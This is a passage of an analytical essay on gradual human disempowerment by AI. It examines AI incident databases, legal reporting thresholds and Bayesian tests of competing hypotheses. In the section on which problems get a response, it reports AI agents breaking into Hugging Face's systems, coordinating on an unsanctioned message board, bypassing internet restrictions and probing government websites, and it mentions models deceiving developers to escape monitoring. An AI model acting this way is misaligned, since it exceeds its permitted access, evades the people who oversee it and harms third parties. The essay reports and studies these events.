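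The most discussed evidence of harm to workers concerns the young. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" research, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Structural models could easily explain this, because beginners often do the routine work that AI can take over first and have the least experience to bargain with.

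The cause is in dispute because software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022. The Stanford economists tried to separate these explanations by comparing different jobs within the same firm. This removes shocks that affect all of a firm's jobs equally, but not a shock that makes the firm stop hiring programmers in particular.

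*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. The study linked surveys of workers to official records of their pay and hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents that can carry out long tasks were common, so the result is better evidence about early chatbots than about the tools companies use now.

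Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and found that those who delegated most were the most hopeful about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They also expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs. The sample doesn't represent the whole workforce. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and people who had already lost work to AI may have had little reason to pay for Claude. Confidence gives workers leverage only if their employers also believe they would be hard to replace.

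Some businesses have found that certain customers now value human work more. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of businesses had gained customers who wanted a person to do the job, and 14% were earning money by fixing what AI had produced. But businesses that frequently used AI estimated that they were losing 7% of their revenue because customers used AI instead of buying their services. They thought they saved more than twice that amount by replacing outside help with AI, so a firm can save money by using AI even as it loses bargaining power with its own customers.

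The same survey suggests why lost leverage may be hard to find in layoff records. Firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay somebody off. If a bookkeeper retires and the owner buys software instead of advertising the job, no one is dismissed, and the people who might have applied don't know there would have been a vacancy.

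## Why do incident records contain so little of this?

Records of AI harm don't include jobs that firms never advertise, or most of what the structural models predict. People built these records for another purpose. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, follows the example of aviation, where investigators document each failure so that the whole industry can avoid repeating it. A harm enters such a record only if it meets a definition and somebody links it to an AI system, writes about it and categorizes it. If a city council let AI draw up its budget for fifteen years, until nobody there could write one, the loss of that skill would probably fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

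### What the OECD counts as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent over 18 months on its definition of an AI incident, according to its *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the full wording, with notes on how to read it.

The definition requires an "event, circumstance or series of events", and the council's dependence on its software is a circumstance. The "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems must also lead to harm, "directly or indirectly". Ordinary use is enough, so it doesn't matter that the budget software never failed.

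The difficulty starts with the list of harms, of which there are four:

- **Injury or harm to people's health.** Nobody at the council is hurt.
- **Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The town's services run as well as ever.
- **Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights.** The councillors keep every right they had. Similarly, the furniture maker broke no labour law when her bookkeepers lost their leverage.
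- **Harm to property, communities or the environment.** "Communities" might cover a town whose elected council can no longer plan its own spending.

Perset and Aranda's notes support a broad reading of the definition. Harm to democratic processes can count as harm to communities or, in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, as disruption. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, and the harm can last a long time. The OECD also defines an "AI disaster", which disrupts a society, may exceed its capacity to cope, and can be widespread and long-lasting. An official who wanted to record the council's decline could therefore find grounds to do so. If such cases are missing from the records, part of the reason must be how people apply the definition.

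The rule about accumulation still only counts smaller incidents that are each harmful. It would miss the council's fifteen annual decisions to renew its software contract, because each one made sense and did no harm. The OECD also defines a "hazard" as a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. That definition comes closer because no harm has to have happened yet, but somebody would have to argue that one of the listed harms could plausibly follow.

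### What companies must report by law

Legal definitions are narrower. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the four outcomes that make an incident "serious" under the European Union's AI Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), aims to follow the OECD's framework where possible, but the Act's list omits "communities", the only word that might have covered the council.

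Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The provider has at most 15 days from when it learns of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines make sense for a crash, but the council's supplier would never learn of an incident, because it would only see a satisfied customer renew its contract again.

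Most recorded incidents would fall outside this duty anyway. The MIT AI Risk Repository estimates that 26% of incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems the Act would class as high-risk.

The Act's high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were due in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says an amending law moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Lawyers differ on whether the delay covers incident reporting. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties, while Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to three sections of the Act's third chapter, which don't include Article 73, the incident-reporting rule. The difference may be small in practice, because those sections contain the rules for deciding which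 systems are high-risk.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their deadlines are similar, with an additional five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A gradual loss of influence might never be resolved, in which case the final report would never be due.

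California's SB 53 is narrower still. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If 2,000 firms each lost $1 million over several years because they had trusted AI with their purchasing, they would lose $2 billion in total, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, where a structural model would predict some of the most important delegation.

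Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Three of them require actual harm, and two of those require death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report this even if it has harmed no one, but it concerns only the abrupt kind of catastrophe.

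None of this makes the laws badly designed. Governments need to hear about emergencies quickly, and a company can comply with a reporting duty only if it can tell when the duty applies. A supplier couldn't comply with a duty to report that its customers had lost too much influence, because it couldn't tell when that had happened.

### Which system did it, and who wrote about it?

The AI Incident Database uses a looser test than either law. It accepts an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Its editors still have to consider causes, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why a cause can be impossible to establish. A system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and often nobody can find out whether it would have.

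Knowing which developer supplied a system may not help explain a structural harm. If one supplier had refused to sell to the council, a competitor would have replaced it, as with the companies in Critch's production web. Each supplier could therefore say truthfully that its product made no difference, although the council would have kept its skills if none of them had sold to it. An incident form that records the developer's name has no place to record the role of the market.

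The database also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents in March 2025, supported by 4,743 reports, mainly from news and trade media, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD's monitor similarly finds incidents in reputable media outlets, chosen by their web traffic. The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly, which would help with harms that have victims but no press coverage, though less with the council, where nobody thinks of themselves as a victim.

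A newspaper might report that the council had bought the software, or a scandal if the budget turned out to be wrong, but it is unlikely to report that the council used the same software as last year. Companies know more than journalists but seldom add to the record. Since the editors began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one.

Editors do make exceptions. Paeth and colleagues describe an entry about YouTube, whose recommendations allegedly showed more election fraud content to the people most sceptical of the election result. The editors accepted the case as a harm to society, although it isn't clear that any individual viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues say such cases may be among the most pressing to identify and are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The database also keeps "issues", which are harms that have not yet occurred or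 been detected. A determined contributor could probably get the council's story accepted as an issue.

### What the categories contain

The AI Incident Database has categories that would fit a case of gradual disempowerment. It sorts incidents using categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of the risks that researchers and organisations have described. Two of the repository's seven domains cover much of what the structural models predict. "Human-computer interaction" includes people delegating key decisions to AI and losing control or autonomy. "Socioeconomic and environmental harms" includes the concentration of power, worse jobs, the devaluation of human effort, competitive races and governance failure.

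Very few cases are there. The table uses a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 28.6% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22.2% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11.0% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 7.7% |
| Human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together | 40 | 4.0% |

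The page gives counts only for the five largest domains, which add up to 948. Its other fields each add up to 988, so the last row is the difference, 40. Not all of those 40 incidents concern a loss of influence, because the two remaining domains also include, for example, unsafe reliance on AI in a medical emergency and environmental harm from data centres. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, reports no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year.

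The same two domains are much more prominent in the literature behind the categories. In its first edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) collected 777 risks from 43 documents, and roughly a quarter of them fell into these two domains. The comparison is loose because a document may list deepfake fraud once, while a database gains an entry each time the press covers a new victim. Researchers may also write a great deal about harms that never happen. Even so, the gap between about a quarter and 4% needs explaining. Either these harms are still rare or the records miss them, and we can't tell which from the counts.

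The counts also have weaknesses. In Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a language model summarises the reports on each incident and assigns a domain, then rates the severity of the harm in a separate step. In spot-checks, its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Mylius calls the patterns illustrative. The repository has since reported that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

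Misclassification alone probably can't explain the gap. If 5% of the 948 incidents classified in the larger domains belonged with the 40, moving them would raise that count to about 87, still under 9% of the total. The data may also be out of date. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025, so the 988 classified ones probably include few from the following year, when companies began to delegate much more to AI.

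The classifier also assigns each incident to only one domain. Suppose staff at the benefits office have stopped checking the AI's drafts, and a claimant loses her payments because of an error they would once have caught. The newspaper reports the error. The classifier would probably file the case under "lack of capability or robustness", the largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, so the decline in checking would not be counted.

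Some evidence of disempowerment may therefore be filed under the wrong categories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read reports from the same database to determine how each harm occurred, and warns that policies aimed only at AI models could neglect failures of human oversight. Reading old incidents this way could recover some of the evidence missing from the domain counts, but only where something eventually went visibly wrong.

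### A scandal that counts once

Even when a slow institutional harm is recorded, it can appear as a single incident. The AI Incident Database has one entry, Incident 101, for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families faced severe debts, and many children went into foster care. The government eventually resigned over the affair.

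Paeth and colleagues use it to show why incidents can be hard to date. They say it is unclear when the authorities brought the faulty components into their decisions, so the incident has no definite start. It has no definite end either, because the harm to families continues after an agency stops using an algorithm. The editors could have entered every family separately, but that would have hidden the fact that the cases belonged to one policy and one system.

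Counting a long scandal as one incident distorts the totals, and so does counting each victim separately. Suppose a database has 50 entries a year, and one of them is a scandal that harmed 10,000 families over six years. As a single entry, it makes up 2% of that year's incidents and none in the other five. If the editors instead entered each family in the year it was accused, and the accusations were spread evenly, the scandal would add about 1,667 entries a year, far more than all the other incidents combined. No rule for counting incidents sensibly represents both the scandal and a car crash, because the scandal is better described by how long it lasted and how many people it affected.

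Families in this case had lost money and children, and the state had violated their rights, so the harm fitted the OECD's list easily and became an entry. Gradual disempowerment might involve the same habit of trusting a system over a citizen's objections, but with mostly correct decisions, so there would be fewer victims and less for a journalist to uncover. However, the scandal doesn't support the idea that people would never notice, because they did notice, and a government then fell.

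### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much AI people were using. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the harms, or use may have doubled. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than eleven months. If the average number of incidents per business using AI stayed the same, the total would rise by about 42% even though no system had become less safe.

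Self-driving cars largely avoid the problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For other uses of AI, nobody has a measure of total use to divide incidents by. There is no register of synthetic videos, so the number of deepfake scams can't be compared with a total. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to report how many hiring decisions AI affects.

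The right denominator isn't always obvious either. For healthcare, Santoro offers every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which AI is active. If a hospital had 12 harmful events in a year, with 600,000 outputs, 20,000 assisted decisions and 8,000 encounters, its rate would be 2 per 100,000 outputs, 60 per 100,000 decisions or 150 per 100,000 encounters. All three rates are correct, but you can't tell from any of them whether AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

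For gradual disempowerment, the denominator of an incident rate matters in itself, because it measures how much has been delegated to AI. Suppose a country's public offices delegate 1 million decisions to AI in one year and report 100 incidents. Five years later they delegate 10 million and again report 100. The incident rate has fallen by 90%, which would be a real achievement. But the tenfold rise in delegation is the change a structural model predicts, and a safety statistic uses it only as a divisor. The list of incidents doesn't show it at all, so a flat count is compatible with very rapid change.

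Better denominators would therefore give researchers a useful delegation series almost as a by-product, though not a measure of influence.

### Which problems get a response?

What people record also depends on what they think is urgent, and in 2026 an incident shaped their priorities. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The case had a date, a victim, a named developer and wide press coverage, so it would meet all the criteria for recording an incident that the council's decline does not meet.

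The response was fast. On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but according to Axios its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

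Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his appeal on a trend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he wrote that AI systems improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the need to slow down and promised to match that commitment.

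Inspection is a smaller step than a pause. OpenAI halted more training later that month, again because of an incident. Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

This looks like evidence that incidents lead to action while trends lead only to promises, but one summer is a small sample. OpenAI could pause its own training without anyone's agreement, whereas Amodei's second and third steps need rivals and foreign governments to join in. His essay also appeared two months after the breach, which may have made people more willing to listen. Measurement also prompted at least one pause. On August 7, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability,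 and it stopped any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The company had decided in advance what such a finding would mean, but nobody has set a comparable threshold for the share of decisions a government hands to AI.

Researchers may overlook slow harms too. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 forum post by Kulveit, describes patterns in conversations he had about gradual disempowerment while working on the idea. He compares one common pattern to a shell game, in which the pea is never under the cup the player lifts. Someone relies on the state to protect people from the economy, then on culture or the economy to keep the state responsive. In another pattern, which he calls a flinch, people approach the question but then move to a more comfortable one, such as how to align a single AI system, or assume that future AI will work out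 the answer.

These are one advocate's impressions of people who disagreed with him, and "flinching" is a convenient explanation for any objection. Davidson, for example, addressed the argument directly and still found the outcome unlikely. But the habit Kulveit describes could affect the records even if few people had it. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, while most contributors had submitted only one. The database's contents therefore depend largely on what those few people look for.

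## How much should an incident, a quiet year or a rising trend change belief?

Even people with a complete record of AI harms would have to decide how far each entry should change their minds. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To use it, we multiply the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio:

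new odds = old odds × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

P(observation | A) is the probability of the observation if hypothesis A is true. Suppose the furniture maker thinks there is a 50% chance that her bookkeeping system has a fault. A faulty system would produce a wrong total in 40% of months, and a sound one in 10%, because of typing errors. If she finds a wrong total, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, so the odds of a fault rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If a sound system produced wrong totals as often as a faulty one, finding one wouldn't change the probability of a fault.

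The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so an observation that fits a theory perfectly gives it no advantage over a rival that fits equally well. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a forum post, traces the habit of considering several explanations at once to an 1897 article by T. C. Chamberlin, and notes that the CIA later used a handbook that taught a similar method.

### One incident and three hypotheses

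We assume for now that exactly one of three models is true. D is structural disempowerment. T is an abrupt model, in which a misaligned system takes control in a short episode. N is ordinary technological change, in which AI transforms work much as electricity did and people stay in charge. Each starts with a probability of one third. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

In a serious misalignment incident, an AI system might deceive its developer and break into another company. Under T, we give such an incident a probability of 0.5 in any year, because systems that will one day seize control would probably misbehave earlier. Under D and N, the probability is 0.1, because misalignment plays no special part in either.

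| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of an incident | After an incident | Chance of a quiet year | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 33% | 0.1 | 14% | 0.9 | 39% |
| T | 33% | 0.5 | 71% | 0.5 | 22% |
| N | 33% | 0.1 | 14% | 0.9 | 39% |

After the incident, D has lost more than half its probability. But the incident was equally likely under D and N, so the odds between them are still 1 to 1. D fell only because T rose and the three probabilities have to add up to 100%.

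Quiet years are evidence against T, but they don't show whether people are losing influence or keeping it. After five in a row, D and N would each stand at 49%, so it would be a mistake to treat the lack of incidents as confirmation of a gradual decline.

### When two hypotheses can both be true

Assuming that only one of the three is true simplifies the arithmetic, but D and T could both be true. Firms and governments could hand over most decisions under competitive pressure, and a misaligned system could then take the rest.

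Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. The philosopher Harman's *Competition for Evidential Support* gives an everyday version of the problem. A detective investigating Albert's death would normally treat "Albert was strangled" and "Albert was poisoned" as rivals, although a determined murderer could have done both. He would not treat "Albert's heart stopped" as a rival to strangling, because strangling may be what stopped it.

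Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that hypotheses that are consistent with each other can still compete, either directly or through the evidence. They can compete through the evidence when both explain the same observation. If generals find that their automated forces ignore an order, either D or T could explain it, and proof that the systems had rebelled would leave less for D to explain. In the invented example, D does not explain the incident, so accepting T takes no support away from D.

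We can redo the calculation without assuming that only one hypothesis is true. D and T each keep a probability of one third but are now independent. The chance of an incident depends only on whether T is true, and N now means that neither D nor T is true.

| Possibility | Before | After an incident | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and T | 11% | 24% | 7% |
| D only | 22% | 10% | 26% |
| T only | 22% | 48% | 14% |
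| Neither (N) | 44% | 19% | 52% |
| **D in total** | **33%** | **33%** | **33%** |

The incident raises T to 71%, as before, but doesn't change D. The first version mistakenly left out the possibility that both are true. Schupbach and Glass used computer simulations to show how assuming that hypotheses are mutually exclusive can distort scientific reasoning. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, discusses a related puzzle, in which a hypothesis with one cause competes with one that adds a second cause, even though the second hypothesis seems to entail the first. Listing "T only" and "D and T" separately avoids that confusion.

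The assumption that D and T are independent may also be wrong. Companies racing each other may both skip safety tests and hand over decisions, which would make D and T more likely to occur together. If D has a probability of 1/2 when T is true and 1/4 when it isn't, D still starts at 33%, but an incident raises it to 43%. An early takeover could instead cut a slow decline short. If the two probabilities are 1/6 and 5/12, the incident lowers D from 33% to 24%. Investigating the incident's causes could help to decide between these cases. For example, if engineers had dropped a test because a rival was about to launch, the incident would also be evidence of the competitive pressure that D depends on.

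### Rising delegation and failed attempts to reverse it

To distinguish D from N, we need observations that are more probable under one than the other. Rising delegation is weak evidence because it is likely under both. If its probability is 0.95 under D and 0.9 under N, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and observing it raises the probability of D from 50% to 51%, assuming D and N are the only possibilities. Twenty such observations would roughly triple the odds of D if they were independent, but successive surveys of the same businesses mostly record the same rise again.

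A halt in delegation would be more informative. Its probability is 0.05 under D and 0.1 under N, so it would halve the odds on D. A rise in AI use is therefore weak evidence for the structural models, but a long plateau in places where AI was cheaper and just as good would be fairly strong evidence against them.

Attempts to take work back from AI are even better evidence. Suppose the city council tries to draw up its own budget again. We might give failure a probability of 0.6 under D and 0.2 under N, in which hiring and retraining are slow but possible. If D starts at 50%, a failure would triple its odds and raise it to 75%, while a success would halve its odds and lower it to 33%.

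Sienicki and Sienicki rate people's present influence separately from the chance that those people will lose it for good, which helps explain why this test is so informative. A council that leaves everything to its software has little influence over the budget today, but only an attempt to take the work back tests whether the loss is permanent.

A failure to take a function back is informative when the people with authority over it wanted it back, spent a realistic amount of money and time trying, and still couldn't do it. If the councillors work on the budget for a week and decide they prefer the software, they have changed their minds, which we would expect under either hypothesis. Being unable to switch back quickly is also weak evidence, since few firms could return to paper ledgers at short notice and nobody thinks spreadsheets have disempowered them.

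How much the results should change belief also depends on who reports them. Suppose ten councils try, their chances are independent, and newspapers cover only failures. The probability of at least one failure is almost 1 under D and about 0.89 under N, so a single news story multiplies the odds on D by only about 1.1. A full count could change the odds far more. Six failures and four successes would multiply the odds on D by about 46, while two failures and eight successes would divide them by about 28.

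### The strongest case for ordinary change

The best-developed version of N is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they didn't call it boring or unimportant.

Their argument starts from the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people who build simple apps with it as early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century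 technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these delays give people many chances to shape what happens. A better model doesn't remove the obstacles, because many of them lie in law, habit and organisation. They therefore predict slow effects even if AI improves very fast, and ask readers not to treat a disappointing or impressive new release as evidence either way.

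Slow effects don't distinguish N from D, because the structural models also predict them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a slow process gives people time to decide how to use AI, while on the structural view the same process gradually reduces their power to act on what they decide.

N is compatible with harmful competition. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in law and scientific research, productivity gains from AI feed arms races that bring society little benefit. They also worry about the direction of capitalism even without a rogue system, and compare this concern with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. N and D could therefore agree about much of the next decade, and the useful way to distinguish them is by whether people can still reverse what they have delegated.

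Narayanan and Kapoor have developed their view since the first essay. In the 2025 guide, they call it as much a prescription as a prediction, and concede they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They doubt that even this would produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Their concession matters more now that Amodei says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen.

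Narayanan and Kapoor went further in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, who expect AI to transform the world much faster. They accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, work by itself and coordinate at least as well as the most capable people. At the two-day workshop in July 2025 that led to the statement, participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If people with views that far apart expect similar events for several years, those events will do little to show who is right, and the same may be true of N and D.

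In 2026 Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that these were separate arguments. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up and how resilient society is. They admit that the US government's efforts on resilience have been underwhelming.

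This admission also matters for D, because slow change helps people only if their institutions can use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the weak response so far on decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. Those problems are older than modern AI, so the weak response is little evidence for D. A government that grew steadily worse at responding as it delegated more to AI would be much better evidence.

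Critics also object to the framework on other grounds. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor can't infer that AI is normal from its effects being gradual at first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. These objections weaken N but don't favour D in particular, because someone who expects a sudden takeover could make both.

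### Where the two accounts disagree

Medicine is a good test. Surveys find that most American doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors reported using a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing their decisions to AI. A structural model instead predicts that hospitals will press doctors to see more patients, that doctors will check AI output less, and that the rules will loosen to match common practice.

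The table sets out this test and five others. The entries under D, and some under N, are inferences from the arguments on each side.

| Observation | What N predicts | What D predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations try to take work back from AI | Most succeed, at some cost | More of them fail as delegation deepens |
| Doctors use AI for more diagnoses | They still overrule it when it is wrong | They overrule it less, even when it is wrong |
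| AI takes over most routine office work | People move into directing AI, and employers need them there | People keep the job titles but have little bargaining power |
| Some firms keep humans in charge | They hold their own in many markets | They lose ground to firms that don't |
| A government limits AI in courts or policing | The limit lasts, or lawmakers replace it with a better one | Exceptions multiply as the limit becomes more expensive |
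| Similar harms happen repeatedly | Institutions learn and respond faster | Each response achieves less than the last |

The row on government is especially useful because the signatories of the joint statement, including Narayanan and Kapoor, all say that people shouldn't let current AI control critical systems such as government decision-making. If governments give AI that control anyway because rival states have, competition will have overridden a limit that people with very different expectations about AI all supported.

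Some eye-catching results would do much less to distinguish N from D. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat trained humans at either, that would count against their framework, but it would support D only indirectly, since a government with an excellent forecasting system could still be free to ignore it.

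### Is a theory without incidents unfalsifiable?

A theory that expects no datable failure may look impossible to refute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against a different theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The paper calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and "no testable predictions about earlier systems". It also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining each new piece of evidence after the fact.

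Barnett and colleagues compare friendly AI systems to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but we don't believe that without specific evidence. A careful poisoner and a kind colleague are about equally likely to offer cookies, so the offer has a likelihood ratio of about one and doesn't change our belief, which starts low because poisoners are very rare. A quiet, efficient benefits office is similar, because it is expected under both D and N. But nobody knows how common disempowerment is in societies that don't need human work, because no such society has existed. The starting probability for D has to come from an argument about incentives, and people who find that argument weak can reasonably start lower than one third.

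Defenders of the structural models have reasonable answers to rising wages, steady leverage and a successful protest. But if they make a habit of explaining away every result, they could make the models unfalsifiable, and the models would then predict nothing.

This flexibility limits the support D can gain, because a prediction can strongly support a theory only if its failure would have counted against the theory. Suppose D's defenders say there is a 50% chance that leverage will fall over the next decade, while a fall has a 30% probability under N. A fall would then multiply the odds of D over N by only about 1.7. If the defenders had said 90%, a fall would have multiplied the odds by 3, but a decade without one would have divided them by 7.

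The structural models can be refuted because they are about offices, courts and firms that already exist. They would be refuted if AI did most of the work in several industries for a decade and, in that time, workers and taxpayers kept their leverage, most attempts to take decisions back from AI succeeded, and organisations that kept humans in charge didn't shrink. On the invented numbers, two failures in ten such attempts would lower the probability of D from 50% to about 3%, even without the other findings. Lasting recoveries of human influence after protests, which Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios neglect, would count against D too.

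Narayanan and Kapoor recall a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to describe the coming years. His forecasts about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged. The distinctive claims of a structural model are all about social effects. One forecaster is a small sample, but his record is a separate reason not to be very confident in D until some of its predictions have come true.

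### Testable, but perhaps too late

The most serious weakness of D is that strong evidence for it would arrive late. In the second year of the city council's contract, the old budget staff might still live nearby, so an attempt to take the work back would almost certainly succeed whether D or N was true. If the chance of success were 0.95 under D and 0.97 under N, a success would lower the odds on D by only about 2%. The same attempt would be far more informative by the fifteenth year, but a failure that convinced the councillors of D would also mean that they could no longer write a budget.

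A model can therefore be testable in principle even if the decisive evidence arrives only after the loss. Models of abrupt takeover have the same problem, because the takeover itself would be the decisive evidence, but earlier incidents might give some warning. The warning signs of a slow decline are trends, which take time to measure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the priorities for research on gradual disempowerment include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until those thresholds are known, nobody can tell how much warning a trend provides.

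How much time is left to act when a trend is reported depends on how far the decline can go before recovery becomes impossible. In an invented example, 80% of the staff in a government department can do its work without AI at the start, and the share falls by five percentage points a year. Researchers test the staff at the start and every two years after that, and they want five results before they announce a trend, so they report after eight years. If the department could still recover with only 20% of its staff able to do the work, the share reaches that level after twelve years, which leaves four years to act. If recovery needs 50%, the department lost the ability to recover two years before the report.

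The researchers could report after fewer results, but they would raise more false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how people would respond to an alarm. A ban on AI in public offices would be expensive if N is true. Keeping a few officials who can still write a budget without AI would cost little, and they would be useful under either hypothesis if the software broke down.

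## How do other fields track harms that have no single event?

Political scientists and drug regulators both track harms that build up without an obvious event. Democratic erosion is the closest parallel to gradual disempowerment, because citizens can lose influence over their government through a series of steps that are often legal. Drug safety is a more distant comparison, but it gives a clearer rule for which harms people can find by collecting individual cases.

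### How V-Dem measures democracy

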